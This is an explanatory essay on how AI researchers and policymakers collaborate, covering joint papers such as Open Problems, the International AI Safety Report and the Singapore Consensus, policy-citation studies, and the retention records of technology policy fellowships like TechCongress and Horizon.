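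The group mostly didn't have to settle its disagreements. The paper takes no position on whether the policies behind its questions are desirable, and only Reuel and Bucknall endorse everything in it. It therefore treats the dispute over compute thresholds as a question about which properties of a system most reliably indicate risk, and cites Hooker's criticism. People on both sides could sign that, but it doesn't give legislators a threshold to write into a bill.

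### How a question from the other field changes the text

If a model produces something very like a copyrighted picture, a court may have to decide whether the fault lies with whoever collected the data, whoever trained the model or whoever wrote the prompt. To decide, the court would need records that engineers may have had no reason to keep. *Open Problems* turns this legal question into a technical one by asking what methods could produce a reliable log of everyone's contributions, from data collection onwards.

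Technical objections can change policy ideas too. A licensing scheme that requires safety tests before a product goes on sale, much like ordinary consumer protection, could create a false sense of security because current AI tests are not very reliable. Coauthors who hear this while drafting can drop the licence, or make it depend on better tests, before a minister announces it.

Sometimes a single word needs explaining. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) uses "inference" to mean working out another state's real beliefs from unreliable information, but AI engineers usually use it to mean running a trained model. Pozniak and Sania work at Harvard's school of government and were writing for a technical workshop, so they added a footnote to explain the word.

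They also borrowed the six headings of *Open Problems*. After screening nearly 80,000 records, they found only 12 relevant papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy, the great majority of which were about assessing models. The headings made it easy to see what was missing, such as ways for outsiders to access the systems governments use.

### A proposal by four people

A policy proposal can come from a smaller group than the one that wrote *Open Problems*. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) matches possible remedies for AI's harms with the people or bodies that could carry them out. Its four authors were a doctoral student in computer science and communication, a social scientist at an institute for information law, a law professor, and a professor who works on journalism and AI ethics.

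They explain that the law professor was the main expert who checked the project's policy fact sheet. She had served on expert committees for the European Commission, the European Parliament and national regulators, so she knew both the law and the people who would read about it. A reader who doubts a legal point knows whose judgement it rests on. Four people can also settle a disagreement by talking it through, so they need a disclaimer less than 33 people do.

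It is harder to tell what each field contributed to a proposal from a larger group. Velasco and Trager (2025) wrote the policy memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series* with colleagues from 18 institutions, including Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University. The memo marks the "primary authors", who contributed most to its direction and content, and the "main co-authors". These labels show who led the work, but not which field a recommendation came from.

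### Reports that governments commission

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, world leaders asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reviews what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work. Two lead writers, several chapter leads and a larger writing group drafted the text, and staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and the Montreal institute Mila ran the project.

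Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Three groups then reviewed a combined draft: senior researchers; companies and civil society organisations; and a panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The panel's list includes 29 countries, among them China but not the United States, where most leading AI companies are based.

The writers used comments "where appropriate", and Bengio was ultimately responsible for the text. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government. These rules let countries with very different AI policies take part, since none has to accept a conclusion about what to do.

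Consultation changed the new edition considerably. It added specific scenarios and forecasts to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. It also narrowed its subject to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The narrower scope probably makes the report more useful to a security ministry than to the American state committees, which were more concerned with discrimination.

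Such reports age quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By November METR was reporting time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that agents could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The two figures are not directly comparable, but an official still relying on the February one by November would have been badly out of date.

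Government staff played a larger part in the second Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for AI safety research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it after a meeting that Singapore organised in May. An official from the country's media and technology regulator sat on the steering committee, and two others helped coordinate the writing. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, and this time company staff were contributors rather than only reviewers.

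A note at the front of the Singapore Consensus relates the research to policy areas. It often gives a plain description followed by the technical term in brackets, so an official can learn what "uplift studies" are and then use the phrase with a researcher. It also identifies areas where more research is not the main need. The science of protecting children from abusive images, for example, is fairly mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards.

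### Following one paper into an official report

*Open Problems* seems to have had some influence on the Singapore Consensus. Six of the paper's 33 authors contributed to the consensus: Bengio, Bucknall, Hooker, Stephen Casper, Alan Chan and Lisa Soder. Casper was one of its lead writers. The consensus also has a section on "AI ecosystem monitoring", which is one of the six headings in *Open Problems*, though the phrase could have come from elsewhere.

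The executive summary also cites other work by Bucknall and colleagues (dated 2005, presumably a slip for 2025) to support its claim that rival companies and countries often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks. The note for policymakers repeats the claim without the citation, so an official who read only the note would not learn where the claim came from.

Some of the same people worked on both documents, so this may not be influence. They might have put the same ideas into the Singapore Consensus even if *Open Problems* had never appeared. But writing *Open Problems* may have helped them form those ideas or find each other. Soder worked at a think tank when she co-wrote it, and the Singapore Consensus lists her at the EU's AI Office, where any ideas or contacts she gained from the paper could matter more than citations of it.

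### What counting citations can show

Several studies use Overton, an index of policy documents, to count how often those documents cite research. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, matched Overton with more than 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a paper on using language models to write policy briefs, gives the 2024 study's figures by field.

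| Field | Publications cited in at least one policy document |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.34% |
| Life and earth sciences | 5.96% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.72% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.93% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.62% |

Computer science papers may get few policy citations partly because most were never meant for officials. Citations also take years to build up, so an AI paper may be obsolete before policy documents cite it. Policy documents had cited 6.47% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.78% of those from 2019.

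For AI policy, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, collected nearly 10,000 documents and more than 1.6 million links between them and research articles. They found that indirect influence was important, with bodies such as the UN often passing research on to other policymakers, which a count of direct citations would miss. Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, found that AI policy documents mostly cite research in prominent journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. That may disadvantage AI researchers, who publish much of their work at conferences.

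A citation can also reflect an author's standing. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) covers 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations. In climate modelling, a close network of 258 scientists accounted for 30% of the cited work. Influence in AI and data science was more spread out, and the leading authors had no clear core of collaborators.

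Asatani and colleagues identified influential climate scientists by counting how often policy documents cited them, then matched 2,450 of these scientists' papers with papers by others on nearly identical subjects. Policy documents had cited 50.1% of the first group and 28.1% of the second. The researchers suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the difference, but some of the gap was bound to appear because they had selected the scientists by policy citations.

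The citing document may not come from a policymaker. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) points out that Overton includes documents from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. A joint paper can therefore gain a policy citation when the think tank that co-wrote it cites it in a briefing, even if no official reads the briefing. Citation counts also miss influence through conversation, such as when a minister drops a bad idea after talking to one of the authors.

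None of this shows whether mixed teams do better. The closest evidence comes from research on public administration. *Why do some academic articles receive more citations from policy communities?* found that collaboration and work across disciplines can increase policy citations, but that more is not always better.

### Who writes with whom

Research on the social aspects of AI may now depend less on teams from several disciplines. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) reached this conclusion by examining AI papers from 2014 to 2024, labelling each author by the fields of their earlier papers, and sorting the teams by their mix of labels. This method can't classify a civil servant who has never published, because they have no earlier papers to label.

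*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps coauthorship across a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. To get a usable network, it leaves out anyone with only one paper, which removes nearly four-fifths of the authors. That is reasonable for studying academics, but it would exclude a regulator who helped write one important paper. A study of mutual mentoring would need to look up authors' jobs as well as their publications.

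### Should NeurIPS lead?

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI has plenty of research and one good summary of it, the International AI Safety Report, but no established process for experts to reach agreement. He wants NeurIPS to provide that process. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024, and it has a strong reputation outside the field.

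He suggests starting with cheap trials. A working group could meet throughout the year, and a special track could invite papers that survey experts' views or examine why studies conflict. The conference could also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after them.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors try to reach agreement by discussing the evidence instead of voting. If they can't agree, they report the disagreement and use standard terms for how likely something is. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

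Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and that he would begin with technical questions. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires some developers to evaluate models with methods "reflecting the state of the art". Researchers could work out which tests are valid and what they cost, and leave politicians to decide how much cost to impose on companies.

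Bommasani argues that AI researchers can reach agreement despite their divisions, because climate scientists also disagreed strongly, and people with different views of AI's risks can still agree on how to measure them. This is fairly convincing for a narrow question about a test, but less so for his other example, compute thresholds, where the dispute is only partly about evidence.

He also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and thinks rules like those for peer review could manage the conflict of interest. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer can step aside from one paper, but a company researcher may have a stake in nearly every question about AI regulation.

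The trials would also give policy practitioners little to do. Governments help to choose the scope of IPCC reports, whereas Bommasani's working group would consist of researchers, some of whom specialise in policy. If the group included a few officials, they could explain which decision an answer would inform and when they need it.

The gap Bommasani describes may already be closing. After he wrote the paper, the UN set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. He added a note that the panel's role was unclear and might be in jeopardy after remarks by President Trump, but by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were treating the panel as a companion to their own report.

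### A regular place to meet

ICML, another leading machine learning conference, already has a smaller meeting. It hosted a workshop on technical AI governance in Vancouver in 2025 and included a second in its 2026 programme in Seoul, according to ICML (2026). The think tank interface said beforehand that the Vancouver workshop would bring together AI researchers and representatives of governance institutions.

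The 2026 organisers, Soder and Wei, argued in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* that the field lacked a consistent venue of its own. *SoK* (2025) describes a related conference on computer science and law, and others on fairness and accountability that include some papers on regulation. But a researcher who works on checking chips, for example, might not fit easily into any of them.

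The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, lists six workshop papers by one of its teams in its *Summary* (2026). One examines whether developers could evade compute rules by spreading training across many sites, and suggests countermeasures. Two workshops in two years are a good start, though organisers still have to propose the event to ICML and have it accepted.

### Credit, caution and company authors

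Long author lists make it hard to see who did what. Separating lead authors from other contributors helps, and the four-person team's statement helps more. Large groups could add a page on the main changes that people from each field made to the draft. This would show readers how much the collaboration mattered and give newcomers examples of useful objections.

Consensus can also soften claims. Bommasani reports the criticism that the IPCC plays down extreme outcomes because it concentrates on expected ones, which experts can agree on. In AI, experts disagree most about extreme risks. The International AI Safety Report partly avoids the problem because its writers don't need every reviewer's approval. It says progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. This range is honest, but an official could use it to support almost any policy.

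Another obstacle is that, as Bommasani notes, AI researchers give less prestige to work that synthesizes evidence than to new findings. Companies don't seem to reward policy work much either, since *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that policy and governance have consistently been a low priority in corporate research. A special track at NeurIPS would help researchers but do little for a civil servant whose department gives no credit for papers. They may get more from a document they can use at work, such as the two-page policy brief attached to *Open Problems*.

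Coauthors who work for AI companies have an interest in what a joint paper concludes. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports research that found 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events. That research is a reason to check who wrote a joint paper, but it doesn't show that any particular coauthor slanted one. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Huawei, yet it states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability.

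Leaving companies out would also lose information about how their systems fail. The International AI Safety Report let companies comment on a draft, while people from outside the leading AI companies decided what to write. For questions about regulation, this is probably safer than making companies coauthors, provided the writers can check what the companies tell them.

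## Which arrangements led to lasting collaboration?

*Open Problems* had 33 authors, six of whom worked on the Singapore Consensus about two years later, so joint papers can lead to more joint work. But "lasting" can mean that the same people still work together, that a technical person stays in public service, that an office keeps a technical post whoever fills it, or that an institution survives a change of government.

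A TechCongress fellow can stay in public service without staying in the office that hosted them. In 2025 Connor Sandagata worked on AI as a fellow for Senator Mike Rounds, then took a full-time job advising Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and other technology. Rounds's office took another fellow for 2026. Lummis's office, which had hosted a different fellow, gained a technical post. Lummis did not run for re-election in 2026, so the post will end when her office closes in January 2027.

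An institution can also outlast its people. The UK's AI Security Institute has survived two changes of prime minister, although Geoffrey Irving is leaving and Jade Leung has given up her full-time roles. By contrast, USAID, the American aid agency, hosted 133 AAAS fellows between 2018 and 2022 and hired "a number of" them as permanent staff, but the Trump administration closed it in 2025.

### Who stayed, and who counted

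*Training researchers to engage in policy in the United States* (Akerlof, Schenk and colleagues, 2025) found 174 American programmes but little data on what they achieve. Most published follow-up figures are the programmes' own counts of their alumni. TechCongress gives its hiring figures in *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* and *From Fellows to Staffers*, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's. Sarah Schacht, an outside researcher, studied three older fellowships for technologists in government, and FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* summarises her results.

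| Programme | What the figure counts | Result | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, first ten years | Became full-time congressional staff | 30 of 123 | TechCongress |
| TechCongress, 2025 class | Became full-time congressional staff | 5 of 14 | TechCongress |
| TechCongress, alumni | Stayed in the public sector | Over two-thirds, no denominator | TechCongress |
| Horizon, alumni | Full-time policy and government roles | Over 90%, no denominator | Horizon |
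| AAAS, alumni | Gained lasting professional connections | 88%, no denominator | AAAS |
| Code for America, Presidential Innovation Fellows and Fuse Corps | Still in government two jobs later | 76 of 438 | Sarah Schacht |
| Royal Society pairing scheme | Pairs still working together | No figure in its list of past cohorts | Nobody, apparently |

About a quarter of TechCongress fellows have become congressional staff. The share is 24% if all 123 fellows had finished the programme, or 28% if the 123 include the 14 who were still serving in 2025. According to *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, the organisation considers it the clearest success when a host office hires its fellow. Two offices had done so by 2018. Senator Ron Wyden had hired Chris Soghoian, and Senator Brian Schatz had hired Sunmin Kim.

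The total of 30 also includes people who moved to a different office, and it doesn't show how long anyone stayed. Four of the five people hired from the 2025 class stayed with their hosts. One of those hosts, Representative Jan Schakowsky, did not run for re-election in 2026 either, so at least two of the five posts will end about a year after they began.

TechCongress says in a job advertisement that over two-thirds of its alumni stay "in the public sector", but a 2025 post gives the same fraction for "public sector and social impact spaces", a much wider category. Whether Victoria Houed, who was a fellow in Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office, counts as having stayed depends on the definition and the year. She went to the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, then directed AI policy for an office in the Commerce Department, and now works on a way for people to apply for government benefits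 by text message.

Horizon's 90% figure covers "policy and government", which presumably includes think tanks, since Horizon places fellows in them. Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was adding 35 in 2026, so most alumni have had only a few years to leave the field.

Schacht's 17% looks much worse partly because she used a stricter test. A former fellow had to be in government two jobs later, and think tanks didn't count. She relied on LinkedIn, online CVs and similar sources, and a surprising number of fellows, some of whom may have been working in government, had no public trace within a year. About 20% of the fellows became vendors to the government within two years, which may keep them in touch with officials but also gives them a commercial interest.

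The AAAS figure is the only one in the table about relationships, but AAAS doesn't specify whether the lasting connections are with officials or other fellows. Its hosts often continue the arrangement as the people change. For example, the NSF, a US research funding agency, has hosted more than 395 fellows since 2000, each for a year or two.

### Would they have stayed anyway?

People who already want a policy career are more likely to apply for a fellowship, so a high retention rate doesn't show that the fellowship caused them to stay in policy. Soghoian was a technologist at the Federal Trade Commission and the American Civil Liberties Union before he joined Wyden's office, according to TechCongress' *Christopher Soghoian*. He would probably have worked on technology policy without the fellowship, though perhaps not for a senator. Physics Today's *Congressional fellows chart political waters*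 reports that most of one earlier class of science fellows already intended to pursue policy careers.

Measuring what a fellowship adds requires comparing fellows with similar people who didn't get one. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) makes this comparison for four American public service fellowships, none of them specifically about AI. It uses public career profiles to follow 2,141 fellows and finalists. Finalists were people who reached the last stage but were not offered a placement or did not get one. The study compares how each group's employment changed over time, so a steady difference that existed before the fellowship would not count as an effect.

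In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank but was still there eight years after the programme began. This is good evidence that fellowships can keep people in government. But 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point, so a programme can't take credit for every former fellow who does.

The comparison may make the fellowship look more effective than it was, because finalists who withdrew to take a better offer from a company may already have been less committed to government.

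AAAS could run a tighter test. Its committees score and rank the people they interview, about two for each place. The last person accepted and the first rejected may differ by a fraction of a point, so which of them gets in is close to luck. Researchers could follow the people just above and below the cutoff for five years. They would have to decide in advance what counts as staying, and keep track of people who declined a place or can no longer be found on LinkedIn. They should also base the cutoff on the committee's ranking, before offices choose their fellows, because an office may pick someone it already hopes to hire.

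A single AI programme would struggle to gather enough data to compare fellows with near-misses. Suppose two-thirds of fellows and half of near-misses stay in public service. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on that 17-point difference is about 25 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 in each group, the margin falls to about 13 points. TechCongress has about 15 fellows a year and would need seven years to reach 100, so it would make sense to combine its data with Horizon's and AAAS's. Someone rejected by one of the three may also join another, and a study that didn't account for this would underestimate the effect of fellowships.

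A lottery would be a simpler way to test pairing schemes. The Royal Society has far more applicants than places, so it could choose randomly among the suitable ones. Three years later, it could ask both those who got places and those who lost the draw which officials they had worked with in the past six months.

### Three collaborations that continued and one that ended

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has worked with the British government on the International AI Safety Report since the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. They published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The work continued even though Britain elected a different party in 2024 and the lead writers changed between the full editions. Bengio stayed as chair, the AI Security Institute supplied staff to run the project, and international summits gave the team a deadline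 for each edition.

In 2026, Lisa Soder and five of her coauthors on *Open Problems* worked on the Singapore Consensus, and she co-organised a workshop on technical AI governance. The group had no permanent staff to keep it together, but it had a long list of unsolved problems to return to and conferences where its members could meet. Soder's move to the EU's AI Office may have made the group's contact more useful, because she can tell researchers which answers a regulator needs.

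Rahul Hebbar joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican staff in 2025 as a TechCongress fellow working on export controls, and the committee then hired Hebbar to work on the same subject. In 2026 it took on an engineer as a fellow for chip export controls. A newcomer can probably learn the work faster from a colleague who arrived the same way a year earlier. But Republicans lose their House majority in January 2027, so the arrangement may not last.

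Crystal Grant, a geneticist, began a TechCongress fellowship in Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in 2020. She investigated how tenant-screening algorithms could worsen the housing crisis and how algorithms used in medicine could be racially biased. According to Grant's account, published alongside Christina You's *What I Learned From One Year Interning at TechCongress*, her work on medical algorithms prompted the federal government's first investigation of their racial bias. None of the three bills she worked on was introduced. Grant later left Warren's office and Congress, but she still works on AI policy, studying AI and biosecurity at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank.

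These collaborations are easy to trace because they produced job titles and publications. A researcher and an official who have phoned each other every month for five years would leave almost no public record, but they might be the better example of mutual mentoring.

### What keeps people working together

The evidence that a **shared product** sustains collaboration is anecdotal. Participants in England's CAPE programme liked its grants for joint projects, and Bengio's reports gave people a reason to keep meeting. But people can work on the same product at different times without collaborating. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* describes fellows from different years who worked on the same nuclear energy bill, which passed in 2024. They didn't need to work with each other. A report with a next edition, or a test that has to be repeated for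 each new model, seems more likely to keep the same people in touch.

Comparing two programmes gives weak support for **repeated contact**. The matching trial's brief meetings left no visible lasting ties, while CAPE's repeated meetings built some trust. But the programmes differed in many other ways, and people who get on well also choose to meet again.

One British scheme requires repeated contact and a product. According to *Applications now open for OITS 2026 Policy Fellowship*, civil servants work part-time with an academic mentor for six months to answer a question from their own policy area. Twenty took part in 2025. The Policy Insights Unit (2026), which runs the scheme, says past fellows felt more confident about engaging with academics. Since the official brings the question, the academic has a good chance to learn what government needs to know. The unit could find out whether the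 pairs keep collaborating by asking them a year later.

A **paid intermediary** is the only one of these conditions with experimental support, although the matching trial measured researchers' contact with policymakers rather than lasting collaboration. The programme prevented a fall in that contact, but staffers who wanted more help went back to the intermediary instead of the researcher. An intermediary can therefore keep the two professions in touch without any particular pair lasting, and the contact may end when the funding does. Arranging the first two meetings and then leaving the researcher and the official to contact each other directly could encourage lasting pairs.

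The comparative evidence is stronger for **a job at the end of the fellowship**, although it concerns fellows' careers, not mentoring pairs. Some public service fellowships let the host agency hire a fellow directly, avoiding a federal hiring process that takes 98 days on average. Linos and colleagues can't tell whether this explains their result, since fellows also gain experience and a group of peers. One of Schacht's theories is that some fellows who want to stay end up leaving because they don't know to start looking for a job six to eight months before they finish. An early-career TechCongress fellow who finishes in October would need to start between February and April, when many are still learning how the office works. Congressional offices may hire faster than agencies, but a supervisor who hopes to keep a fellow should still say so early.

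The evidence for **protection from political turnover** comes from individual cases. The Geneva seismologists kept working for twenty years partly because institutes at home paid them. The Presidential Management Fellows Program, one of the four in Linos and colleagues' study, had good results, but the Trump administration still dismantled it, as Harvard Kennedy School reports. In 2025 AAAS started a separate fellowship that places scientists in nonprofits, think tanks and companies, which it can still do if federal agencies stop taking them.

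California's fellowship programme found a more durable source of money. *15 Years of California's Science & Technology Policy Fellowship* (Alberts, Brady and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme reached its goal of a $30 million endowment in 2023, with help from the state. The endowment is meant to pay for up to ten fellows a year in perpetuity. Spending 4% of it each year would provide $1.2 million, or $120,000 for each of ten fellows. A hostile budget committee can't easily take that money away, but the programme still has to persuade new legislators to host fellows after every election.
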